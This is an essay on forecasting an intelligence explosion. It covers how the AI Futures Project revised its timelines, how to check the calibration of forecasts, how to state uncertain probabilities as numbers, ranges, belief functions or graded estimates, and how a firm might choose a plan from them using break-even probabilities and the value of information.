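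| Forecast made in | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Faster progress explains only part of the April change. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) shortened their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time (Kokotajlo's fell from 5.5 months to 4). Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because a new Claude model had impressed him. If the time horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, this change alone brings the forecast date forward by six to nine months, out of a total shift of about a year and a half. Someone who tracks only the published dates would mistake this change of judgement for a change in the technology.

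In August the group added two methods, one that extrapolates AI companies' revenue and another that uses *uplift*, meaning how many times faster programmers work with AI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives a simple version of the uplift method. Kokotajlo assumed that uplift was currently 2, a gain of 1 over working without AI, and that this gain would double every five months. Uplift would reach 20 when the gain reached 19, which would take 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and so happen in May 2028.

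This date is very sensitive to the inputs. It would be November 2027 with the doubling time of about 3.5 months that Anthropic's staff surveys imply. It would be spring 2030 with the original five-month doubling time and a present uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value.

All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him slightly more confident. But the same people chose the inputs for every method, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that they may have been unconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. The agreement was therefore weaker evidence than if three separate groups had produced the estimates.

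Less than three months later, on 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues revised their forecasts again, mainly because of a METR estimate of how much faster Anthropic's progress had become. They calculated that AI had multiplied the pace of progress by 1.7. A speed-up that large by November had a probability below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one. They now considered a Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027. Kokotajlo had previously put the chance of one before 2029 at 50%.

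This forecast does not belong in the table, because a Superhuman AI Researcher needs research taste as well as coding skill. But a company whose AI systems can do all its research and coding no longer needs human programmers, so if a Superhuman AI Researcher is likely in 2027, an Automated Coder is likely by the end of 2027 too. In August, Lifland had given the Automated Coder a 10% chance by June 2027 and a 50% chance by January 2030.

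### Whether the movement shows good updating

Forecasters should change their estimates when they learn something, and even a well-calibrated forecaster can make large changes. Suppose Lifland's August figures implied a 20% chance of an Automated Coder by the end of 2027. If a calibrated forecaster starts at 20% on many questions, the estimate will later reach 50% or more on at most 40% of them. At least half of the events that reach 50% must occur, so if more than 40% reached it, more than 20% of all the events would occur. A jump like Lifland's is therefore unremarkable on its own.

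The figure below 4% is more troubling, because it suggests the model was wrong. Suppose someone had 80% confidence in the model, which gave the speed-up a 4% chance, and 20% confidence in an alternative that gave it 30%. After the speed-up, their confidence in the model should fall to 35%, which is (0.8 × 0.04) / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.3).

Lifland and colleagues kept only the model's simulations that matched the new estimate. In those simulations, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. They also used several simple extrapolations, most of which pointed to 2027 as well. Discarding simulations that don't match is a standard way to update if the model's structure is sound and only its inputs were uncertain. If the structure is wrong, the remaining simulations may match the present for the wrong reasons and predict the future poorly. The group looked for the cause of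 the error but reached no firm conclusion.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* provides a more informative correction. Its author had expected AI systems' time horizon to be about four times as long on easy-to-check software tasks as on METR's tasks, but it turned out to be about twenty times as long. Readers can see which assumption failed and ask whether other forecasts share it.

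In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the November revisions but thinks people should have made many of them months earlier, because AI companies had already been describing their internal pace. Mowshowitz also worries that some forecasters are now overreacting. Both criticisms could be right, since someone who ignores several small signals may overreact to an obvious one.

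An organisation can check its own forecasts for overreaction before anyone knows the outcome. If a calibrated forecaster starts at probability *p*, the squares of all later changes should add up to no more than *p* × (1 − *p*) on average. For a starting estimate of 30%, the limit is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If the estimate then moves to 10%, 50%, 20% and 60%, the squared changes add up to 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.45, more than twice the limit. One such total could be chance, but several would suggest that the forecaster is overreacting to news. The check requires the question to stay the same throughout, which is a good reason not to change milestones halfway.

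Forecasters can also react too slowly to new evidence, which leads them to change their forecasts repeatedly in one direction. The AI Futures Project moved its dates later in December 2025 and earlier three times in 2026. Three changes in the same direction would happen by chance about a quarter of the time, so this is only weak evidence of slow updating. The group's record supports treating its dates as provisional but gives little reason to ignore them.

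### Good fits and wrong dates

Von Foerster's 1960 population curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026, three days after the November revision. Li and colleagues describe the curve as a hyperbola in which population is proportional to 1/(*t*\* − *t*), where *t* is the present date and *t*\* is the date of the singularity. On this curve, population doubles each time the remaining time halves.

This curve stayed accurate for a surprisingly long time. The world had about 3 billion people in 1960, 67 years before the curve's singularity. The curve doubles each time the remaining time halves, so it gives 6 billion for mid-1993, when the true figure was about 5.6 billion. Anyone who checked the forecast then would have found an error of less than 10% after 33 years. The remaining time halved again by 2010, for which the curve gives 12 billion, but the true figure was about 7 billion.

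A hyperbola differs from a slower curve mostly near the end, so a good fit before then is weak evidence for the singularity. The AI Futures Project had the same difficulty when it used time horizons. Researchers disagreed about how far the trend would bend upwards, and different answers led to vastly different dates, which is one reason the group looked for other methods.

An intelligence explosion may not become much easier to forecast as it gets closer. In Li and colleagues' randomised model, uncertainty about the remaining time shrinks only in proportion to the time itself. Even someone who knew all the model's inputs exactly would go from forecasting "twenty months, give or take ten" to "two months, give or take one".

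Models can also put the date too late. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when AGI would arrive by comparing the computing power needed to train it with biological quantities, including some based on how the human brain works. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that these comparisons, which were the most disputed part of the model and looked like the weakest, fit later progress well. Yet the model's median of 2053 now seems far too late, and even a 2023 revision to 2043 looks slow.

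### Why a good record may not carry over

Extending a trend is usually the best way to forecast a benchmark score a year ahead. An intelligence explosion would break the trend, so a forecaster who always extrapolates could be accurate every year until the explosion and then miss it. One who expects an explosion every year could be wrong several times before being right about the case that matters most. The first forecaster would have the better short-term record, but that record wouldn't show which of them better understands the feedback loop that could cause an explosion.

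In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks. The most accurate quarter of participants did not lean towards high or low risk. Epoch AI similarly found that people who expected advanced AI early and those who expected it late were about equally accurate in their forecasts for 2025. A planner who picks the best short-term forecasters will therefore still face the same disagreement about long-term risks and when advanced AI will arrive.

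*Superforecasting* (2015), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, reported that experts' accuracy in Tetlock's early research fell towards chance about five years out. Tetlock and Gardner knew of no evidence that anyone could predict politics or economics ten years ahead, beyond the obvious. Tetlock and colleagues later scored forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on changes to national borders, so skill at long range depends on the subject. Both subjects change slowly and have a history to learn from, which makes them easier to forecast than an intelligence explosion.

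*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argues that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit extreme risks badly because feedback comes slowly and good short-term proxies for long-term outcomes are hard to find. The next large set of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030, too late to inform a plan that ends in 2029. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

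AI forecasters' record on ordinary questions may also be a poor guide to how well they can estimate the probability of an intelligence explosion. They now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, and cost far less than a team of superforecasters, so an organisation might reasonably ask one for that probability. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. Every step after the first in the chain from automated research to effects on an organisation is a conditional question. AI systems have improved since, but it is still unclear how much better they are at conditional questions.

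### How many forecasts a test needs

In late summer 2025, the median expert in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gave a 10% chance that by 2027 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. Many of those who gave low probabilities pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven in 25 years. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated, computer-checked proof for another, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to Li and colleagues, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, described that problem as apparently settled.

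About one in ten events given a 10% probability should happen, so the event happening does not show that the 10% forecast was wrong. A superforecaster interviewed in Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* said the question had not felt harder than others, and that its difficulty could be judged only by how accurate people's forecasts turned out to be. A single outcome is not enough to measure that accuracy.

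Suppose a planner trusts two forecasters equally, and one gives a 10% chance of an intelligence explosion within three years while the other gives 20%. If it happens, the planner should favour the second forecaster by two to one. If it doesn't, the planner's confidence in the first should rise from 50% to only 53%, because the first gave that outcome a 90% chance and the second gave it 80%.

Adding more questions helps the planner tell which forecaster is more accurate, but only slowly. Suppose the first forecaster always answers 10% to a set of independent questions, the second always answers 20%, and one of the two is perfectly calibrated. The planner counts how many of the events happen and chooses the first forecaster if the count is low enough.

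| Questions | Side with the 10% forecaster if at most | Chance of error if 10% is right | Chance of error if 20% is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 happen | 10% | 80% |
| 10 | 1 happens | 26% | 38% |
| 50 | 7 happen | 12% | 19% |
| 100 | 14 happen | 7% | 8% |
| 135 | 19 happen | 5% | 5% |

Keeping both chances of error down to 5% takes about 135 resolved questions. The 2022 tournament has 38 so far, spread across all its subjects and with forecasts at many different probabilities. A panel that resolved 20 suitable questions a year would need almost seven years to reach 135.

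Questions about AI are also far from independent. If the questions came in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.3 between the outcomes in each group, the planner would need 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as many questions, or about 500. Even then, the result would measure the forecasters' skill on those questions, which might not extend to forecasting an intelligence explosion.

Larger errors are much easier to find. Ten independent questions are enough to tell whether events that a forecaster gives a 2% chance happen 2% or 40% of the time, with less than a 5% chance of error either way. An organisation can therefore use past forecasts to exclude badly overconfident forecasters, but not to decide between estimates of 10% and 20%.

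## Deciding whether to state one number, a range or no number

An organisation that can't tell whether 10% or 20% is the better estimate could state one number anyway, give a range, or refuse to give a number. The best-known argument for refusing is about a related question, the probability that AI causes human extinction.

### The argument for refusing

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not act on estimates of existential risk from AI. In their view, a forecaster can defend a probability to a sceptic only by counting similar past events, deducing it from a trusted theory, or asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement.

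Car insurers estimate risk by counting past accidents. Their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they include, but that is accurate enough for their purposes. There are no similar events to count for extinction caused by AI. Researchers have tried comparing it to the extinction of animal species and to the industrial revolution, but neither comparison shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

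Astronomers can estimate the frequency of asteroid impacts far larger than any they have observed. They have observed thousands of small impacts, and physics relates an asteroid's size to how often one that large arrives and how much damage it does. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and of how governments respond to it.

That leaves judgement, and judgements differ enormously. In the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least 100 times lower. Narayanan and Kapoor also show why a track record can't settle such a dispute. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Showing reliably which forecaster is better would take roughly a hundred million forecasts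 under the logarithmic score, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, and about a trillion under the Brier score, which squares the error. Someone who greatly exaggerates tiny risks could therefore keep an excellent record.

Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion covers only public policy, and they accept that the same forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. A government that restricts what people may do owes an explanation to the people it makes worse off, and a guess does not provide one.

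### How much of it applies to an intelligence explosion

Nobody has seen an intelligence explosion, so a planner cannot estimate its probability by counting past cases. But an explosion would be an extreme value of something researchers already measure, the pace of AI progress. This makes it a little like a large asteroid impact, since in both cases people have observed small events and want to know about big ones. The comparison is weak because well-tested physics supports the asteroid estimates, while the growth equation is largely untested at the speeds an explosion would involve.

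Nobody has validated any of the existing theories of an intelligence explosion. *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* argues that claims about one rest on weak data and misspecified models. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* warns that even if the model is taken literally, data this noisy "cannot support a precise probability". Chan and colleagues point out that much of the missing evidence exists inside AI companies, so some of it could still become available, but evidence about extinction is much harder to obtain.

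Experts and superforecasters also disagreed less about AI acceleration than about extinction. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median for extinction was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%, a factor of eight. METR's experts and superforecasters gave medians of 20% and 8% for a threefold acceleration of AI progress, a factor of 2.5.

Exaggeration is also easier to detect at these levels. If the cautious forecaster's floor were 10% instead of 1%, a planner would need roughly ten thousand forecasts to detect it instead of a hundred million, according to Narayanan and Kapoor's formula for the logarithmic score. A planner who asked only questions on which the forecasters disagreed would need far fewer. It would still be uncertain whether ordinary forecasting skill carries over to predicting an intelligence explosion.

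The objection about legitimacy mostly doesn't apply to private firms. An insurer that spends its own money on extra reserves doesn't need public consent, but its estimate is as unreliable as a government's, and it loses just as much money if the estimate is wrong. A pension fund is in between, because its trustees have to explain their decisions to the members whose money they invest.

Public bodies also differ in how far they can rely on a rough probability. Narayanan and Kapoor ask for less justification when a government prepares for something like economic disruption than when it restricts AI development. A labour ministry could reasonably use a rough probability to plan retraining, but a regulator that wanted to stop a company from training a model would need reasons that people could accept without trusting the number.

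### Whether refusing a number helps

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) gives the subjectivists' reply that an organisation without a reliable number still has to act. It compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned against the 1986 launch although they had no large statistical trials to support them.

In the earlier example, a $2 million precaution that would save $30 million breaks even at a probability of 2/30, or about 7%, so a firm that turns it down seems to be assuming a lower probability. But that probability could be 1% or 6%, and a firm that is short of cash might decline even at 20%.

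Some choices that seem reasonable don't match any single probability estimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes an example from Daniel Ellsberg, in which an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 others that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which suggests they expect fewer than 30 blue marbles. Many of the same people would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they expect more than 30 blue marbles. They are avoiding bets with unknown odds, and no single estimate of the number of blue marbles explains both choices. Some experiments find this pattern less common than economists usually assume, but it shows that a decision doesn't always imply a probability estimate.

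The philosopher Isaac Levi wrote that someone can decline to give a definite probability because of "a very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence does not justify one. The encyclopedia's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* quotes the passage. This seems right as a description of someone's beliefs, but a colleague who takes this position should still be willing to say whether the probability is above or below the level at which the plan would change. If the colleague can't say even that, the organisation now knows that its decision is based on something other than the forecast.

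Numbers also reveal disagreements that words hide. Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called her view techno-optimistic because she put the probability of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for a probability about a thousand times lower. If Khan had used only the word, they might have thought they agreed with her. They instead conclude that experts turn vague fears into numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague impressions. An organisation can guard against this by keeping the number in the document and leaving out labels such as "optimistic" and "unlikely".

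Stating numbers can also make people appear to disagree when they don't. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* discusses a survey in which college graduates gave a median probability of 2% for extinction from AI by 2100. In a follow-up, members of the same sample saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before giving their answer as "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. The effect may be smaller for an event that people consider fairly likely, but a panel that mixes percentages and odds could still appear to disagree only because its members answered in different formats.

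The last reply is that unreliable estimates weaken the arguments on both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development, and think such restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader of their essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that a policy increases it. They answer objections of this kind by placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. This is a reasonable principle for a government, but it gives an insurer no reason to treat an unreliable estimate of 15% as zero.

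An unreliable estimate doesn't justify choosing a number near the middle of the scale either. titotal imagines a friend who knows nothing about volcanoes and, trying to be modest, gives a 5% chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, roughly 700 times lower. The friend's guess was far too high because most specific, dramatic events don't happen.

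### Correcting a number for a wrong model

When an organisation does state a number, it often starts from a model. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a model gives the probability of an event only on the assumption that the model is sound. The overall probability is:

P(X) = P(X | model right) × P(model right) + P(X | model wrong) × P(model wrong)

In one example, a safety study puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. There is also one chance in a thousand that the study is flawed, and if it is, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, almost all of it from the possibility that the study is flawed.

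They add that the correction hardly matters for a moderately high estimate, where it might change 10% to 10.001%. This assumes that flaws are rare, as they might be in a careful physics paper, but a planner has much less reason to trust a model of an intelligence explosion.

Suppose X is a software intelligence explosion at any date, and the planner starts from 49%, the share of Tadepalli's simulations in which one occurs. Suppose also that the planner has 60% trust in the model. The first part of the sum is 0.49 × 0.60 = 0.294. The second part depends on what happens if the model is wrong:

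- At 2%, the total is 0.294 + 0.02 × 0.40, or about 30%.
- At 10%, it is 0.294 + 0.10 × 0.40, or about 33%.
- At 40%, it is 0.294 + 0.40 × 0.40, or about 45%.

The right figure depends on how the model is wrong. If a shortage of computing power for experiments limits research, as in one version of Whitfill and Wu's analysis, a figure near 2% is appropriate. If the model is wrong because it leaves out full automation, even 40% might be too low. A correction to 49% can therefore raise or lower it, whereas corrections to extremely small probabilities nearly always raise them.

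The level of trust matters too.

| Trust in the model | 2% if wrong | 10% if wrong | 40% if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 21% | 26% | 44% |
| 60% | 30% | 33% | 45% |
| 80% | 40% | 41% | 47% |

The result is still a guess because, as Narayanan and Kapoor would point out, no model can supply the 60% or the 10%. But colleagues can now see both guesses and argue about each one separately.

Ord and colleagues make trust in an estimate easier to judge by splitting it into three questions: whether the underlying theory is adequate, whether the model applies it adequately, and whether the calculations are correct. A planner with 80% trust in the theory, 77% in the model's application of it and 98% in the calculations would have about 60% trust in the estimate as a whole (0.80 × 0.77 × 0.98).

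Each kind of failure has happened in serious work. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left the contribution of lithium-7 out of their model, so they predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. One check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found calculation errors in about 11% of the statistical results.

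A second, independent argument for the same conclusion would justify more trust in it. Most published estimates of the returns to research effort aren't independent of one another, because they rely on versions of the same growth equation and would all be unreliable if it were wrong.

This correction is for a model's output before anyone has adjusted it. A superforecaster who says 8% has presumably already allowed for the chance that the models are wrong, so correcting the 8% would count that chance twice.

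The 49% comes from Tadepalli's simulations, in which the median of the lower of the two returns is 0.99, almost exactly the threshold of 1 for an explosion. About half of the simulations would therefore produce an explosion whether the spread was wide or fairly narrow. A result near 50% can reflect ignorance about the inputs as easily as good evidence for an even chance, and readers can't tell which from the number alone.

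### Ranges, uncommitted belief and grades of evidence

A *probability interval* is the simplest way to show the difference. In the example, a planner who can't choose between 2% and 40% for the case where the model is wrong could report 30% to 45%. Philosophers picture such a belief as a committee in which each member holds one exact probability, and the interval runs from the lowest probability to the highest. When new evidence arrives, every member updates their probability.

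A range still needs exact endpoints, which can be as arbitrary as a single number. Readers may also confuse a range for the probability of an explosion with a range for another quantity, such as Tadepalli's 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52 for the returns on efficiency.

*Belief functions*, whose standard theory comes from Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, go further by leaving some weight uncommitted. As *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) explains, an ordinary probability divides a total weight of 1 among single outcomes, while a belief function can also give weight to a *set* of outcomes without dividing it among them. For an intelligence explosion, the sets are "explosion", "no explosion" and "either". Weight goes on "either" when there isn't enough evidence to divide it between the other two.

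*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, illustrates the idea with a six-sided die. Someone has seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. The *belief* that a star will come up is 1/6, because only one side is known to have a star. The *plausibility* is 4/6, because the three unseen sides might also have stars.

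Lohn also converts these weights into a probability by dividing the weight for an event by the total weight for and against it, ignoring the uncommitted weight. For the die, this gives (1/6) / (3/6), or 33%. Another common method shares the uncommitted weight equally between the outcomes and gives 42%. Both methods use the same evidence, and their results differ only because they treat ignorance differently.

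The approach suits a model that a planner only partly trusts. At 60% trust, 29% of the weight goes to "explosion" (0.60 × 0.49), 31% to "no explosion" (0.60 × 0.51) and the remaining 40% to "either". The belief is 29% and the plausibility 69%. Ord and colleagues' formula gives the same two results if the probability of an explosion when the model is wrong is set at 0% and then at 100%. With the belief function, the planner doesn't have to guess that probability, but the gap between belief and plausibility is very wide. Lohn's conversion would then return 49%, as if the planner had no doubts about the model.

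Belief functions can clarify why people disagree. Lohn considers two groups whose probabilities of an AI catastrophe were 0.1% and 25%. Mathematically, both could give a weight of only 0.0005 to catastrophe. The first group might then give 0.4995 to "no catastrophe", while the second might give it only 0.0015 and leave almost all of its weight uncommitted. The groups would then disagree only about the evidence against a catastrophe.

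Combining several people's belief functions is much less satisfactory. Lohn takes two experts who are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. If they leave the rest of their weight uncommitted, their combined belief is 32%. If they assign the rest to there being no catastrophe, the combined belief is 4% under Dempster's rule and 3% under Ronald Yager's rival rule. These calculations assume that the experts have independent evidence, but forecasters of an intelligence explosion mostly don't. Lohn recommends a different method for people who have read the same material, and concedes that experts have had less practice at stating belief and plausibility than probability.

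An organisation can get most of the benefit by also asking, as Lohn suggests, how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. It should be careful about publishing the plausibility, because many readers would take "69% plausible" to mean "69% likely".

The other option is to state the number with a rating, in words, of the evidence behind it. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) calls this the strength of knowledge, and stresses that it does not rate the quality of the assessment. A careful analyst can still produce a poorly supported number when good evidence does not exist.

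A single grade such as "low confidence" is too vague. *Analytic Confidence* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) separates confidence into the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion and the estimate's responsiveness to new information. These can vary independently. For a fair coin, the evidence for 50% is excellent and more research won't change the estimate. For a software intelligence explosion, the evidence is weak, opinions differ widely and the estimate could soon change a lot. The corrected 33% would fall to 4% if data from AI developers showed that efficiency progress was in the slowest fifth of Tadepalli's range, and rise to 55% if it was in the fastest fifth.

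The table gives the same estimate in each form.

| Form | Estimate | Treatment of a wrong model |
|---|---|---|
| One number | 33% | Assumes a 10% chance of an explosion |
| Interval | 30% to 45% | Assumes a chance of 2% to 40% |
| Belief function | Belief 29%, plausibility 69% | Assumes nothing |
| Number with a grade | 33%; weak evidence, wide disagreement, likely to move | Assumes 10% and warns the reader |

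For most organisations, the best choice is to state a number with an interval and a grade. The number allows calculation, and the interval and grade discourage people from relying on it too heavily. Giving no number makes sense when the question is too vague to have an answer, or when a public body would use the number as its main reason for restricting other people.

### What to put in a planning document

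Like the 49% behind it, the 33% has no date and covers only the second step of the chain. Suppose an insurer gives a 50% chance that AI systems automate AI research by the end of 2028 and, if the feedback loop then sustains itself, a 50% chance that the effects reach its claims by the end of 2030. The software route contributes 0.5 × 0.33 × 0.5, or about 8%. The insurer also assumes that if research is automated but the loop fails on existing chips, new chips still produce an explosion that affects its claims in a fifth of cases. That adds about 7 percentage points.

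| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Event and deadline | An intelligence explosion, as the forecast question defines it, affects the insurer's claims by the end of 2030 |
| Number | 15% |
| Range | 8% to 26% |
| Evidence for | AI progress at one leading company has already sped up, and most estimates of the returns to research effort are above 1 |
| Evidence against | Experiments may need more chips than companies have, and no explosion has ever happened |
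| Grade | Weak evidence, wide disagreement, moderately likely to move |
| Unmeasured judgements | 60% trust in the model, 10% if it is wrong, and every other step in the chain |
| What would change it | Developers' data on efficiency progress |

The range comes from varying the first and last steps between 40% and 60%, the middle step between 30% and 45%, and the allowance for new chips between 10% and 30%. The estimate reaches the top of the range only if every input takes the value that raises it most, and the bottom only if every input takes the value that lowers it most.

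Working through the entry also shows which information is worth getting. Data on efficiency progress could put the middle step between 4% and 55%, but the insurer's total would stay between about 11% and 18% if the allowance for new chips didn't change. The insurer might learn more from studying how its own claims would respond.

The entry should name the people who made the estimate and give its date. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends treating experts' probabilities as degrees of belief to update as evidence arrives, and readers can't do that without knowing when the estimate was made. The range and grade should be in the same sentence as the number, as in "15% (8% to 26%), on weak evidence", because people who copy a figure into a presentation rarely copy the paragraph below it.

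## Turning the estimate into a decision

An organisation cannot choose a plan from an estimate such as "15% (8% to 26%)" alone. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that a 20% forecast gives little information about whether a given action would change the probability. They add that two people who accept the same forecast can choose differently because they have different aims, options and tolerance for risk. The organisation also needs to know how each plan would turn out with and without an intelligence explosion.

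### Payoffs and break-even probabilities

A hypothetical software firm must pick one of three plans for the next three years. Under full commitment, it immediately rebuilds its products and staffing around far more capable AI. Under staged commitment, it builds a smaller version of this that it can expand later. Under the ordinary plan, it assumes that AI will keep progressing at roughly its present pace. The table gives the firm's payoffs in millions of dollars, where "explosion" means an intelligence explosion that affects the firm within the three years.

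| Plan | Explosion | No explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Full commitment | +300 | −60 |
| Staged commitment | +160 | −10 |
| Ordinary plan | −100 | +20 |

The firm is too small to affect whether an intelligence explosion happens, so the probability is the same under every plan. A leading AI developer could not assume this.

Some decisions don't need a probability. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, describes a businessman who would buy a property if the Republican won the next presidential election and would also buy it if the Democrat won. He can buy without forecasting the election. By the same reasoning, the firm could discard a plan worth +150 if an explosion happens and −15 if it doesn't, because staged commitment is better in both cases. None of the three plans in the table can be discarded this way, so the firm needs to know something about the probability.

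An organisation can choose between the plans without a precise probability. Compared with the ordinary plan, staged commitment is worth $30 million less if there is no explosion and $260 million more if there is. The two plans have the same expected value when *p* × 260 = (1 − *p*) × 30, so the break-even probability is 30/290, or about 10%. Moving from staged to full commitment costs another $50 million without an explosion and gains another $140 million with one, so the break-even probability for that step is 50/190, or about 26%.

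| Probability of an explosion | Full | Staged | Ordinary | Highest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −42 | −1.5 | +14 | Ordinary |
| 20% | +12 | +24 | −4 | Staged |
| 40% | +84 | +58 | −28 | Full |

The firm therefore only has to decide whether the probability is below 10%, between 10% and 26%, or above 26%. Estimates of 12% and 25% lead to the same plan, although one is about twice the other. The recommended plan does change between 9% and 11%, but choosing the wrong plan in that range loses the firm little. If the true probability is 11%, a firm that chooses the ordinary plan gives up only $1.9 million in expected value.

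The range of 8% to 26% narrowly rules out full commitment. Choosing staged commitment would lose the firm $6.8 million compared with the ordinary plan if 8% is right, while choosing the ordinary plan would lose it $45 million compared with staged commitment if 26% is right. Most firms would readily choose staged commitment, even though the break-even probability between the two plans lies within the range.

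Errors in the payoffs can matter as much as errors in the probability. If staged commitment lost $30 million rather than $10 million when no explosion occurred, it would be the best plan only for probabilities between about 16% and 18%, and full commitment would be best at 20%. A planning team that spends far more time on the probability than on the payoffs is probably dividing its time badly.

### What better information is worth

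Suppose the firm's estimate is 20%, so it favours staged commitment, with an expected value of $24 million. If it could learn for certain whether an explosion was coming, it would commit fully in the 20% of cases where one was and keep the ordinary plan in the other 80%. The expected value would then be 0.2 × $300 million + 0.8 × $20 million, or $76 million. The difference, $52 million, is the *value of perfect information*, and the firm should not pay more than this for any forecast. With perfect information, the firm would never choose staged commitment, because that option is attractive only when the firm doesn't know what will happen.

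Real research is worth much less. Suppose a study gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not an explosion is coming. A "yes" would raise the probability from 20% to 50%, and the firm would commit fully. A "no" would lower it to about 6%, and the firm would keep the ordinary plan. This study is worth about $23 million. A study that is right 60% of the time is worth only $0.8 million. A "no" would leave the firm with the same plan, and a "yes" would raise the probability to 27%, where full commitment is barely better than staged commitment. Information has value only when it could change the plan, and it has little value if the new plan is only slightly better.

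The firm can also calculate the value of settling a dispute between experts. Suppose the 20% is an average of two theories, one implying 5% (with a weight of four sevenths) and the other 40% (three sevenths). If the firm learned which theory was right, it would choose the ordinary plan under the first and full commitment under the second, with an average expected value of $44 million. Settling the dispute is therefore worth $20 million, well under half the value of knowing the outcome.

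These calculations assume that the information arrives while the firm can still use it, which may not happen. In Li and colleagues' randomised model, if progress comes in many small steps, a decision based on the data comes after about seven months on average, leaving nine to eleven months before the model's singularity. If progress comes in a few large jumps, the decision comes after a tenfold speed-up, leaving roughly one to three months. A firm that needs a year to retrain its staff would gain almost nothing from information that late.

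### The cost of acting on the wrong estimate

A firm that puts the probability at 5% will choose the ordinary plan. If the right figure is 40%, that plan has an expected value of −$28 million, compared with +$84 million for full commitment, so the error costs $112 million. A firm that puts the probability at 40% when 5% is right will commit fully, with an expected value of −$42 million, compared with +$14 million for the ordinary plan, so the error costs $56 million.

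| Plan chosen | Expected loss from error if 5% is right | Expected loss from error if 40% is right |
|---|---|---|
| Full commitment | 56 | 0 |
| Staged commitment | 15.5 | 26 |
| Ordinary plan | 0 | 112 |

For this firm, relying on the low estimate is twice as dangerous as relying on the high one. This result depends entirely on the payoffs, so a firm with more to lose from committing early could find the opposite. Staged commitment is not the best plan at either probability, but the firm never loses very much by choosing it.

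These are also averages. If the firm keeps the ordinary plan and an explosion happens, it ends up $400 million worse off than with full commitment. If it commits fully and there is no explosion, it ends up $80 million worse off than with the ordinary plan.

### Choosing with a range

Suppose the firm cannot settle on 20% and will say only that the probability is between 5% and 40%. Both break-even probabilities fall inside that range, so the firm can no longer choose a plan by expected value alone. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases.

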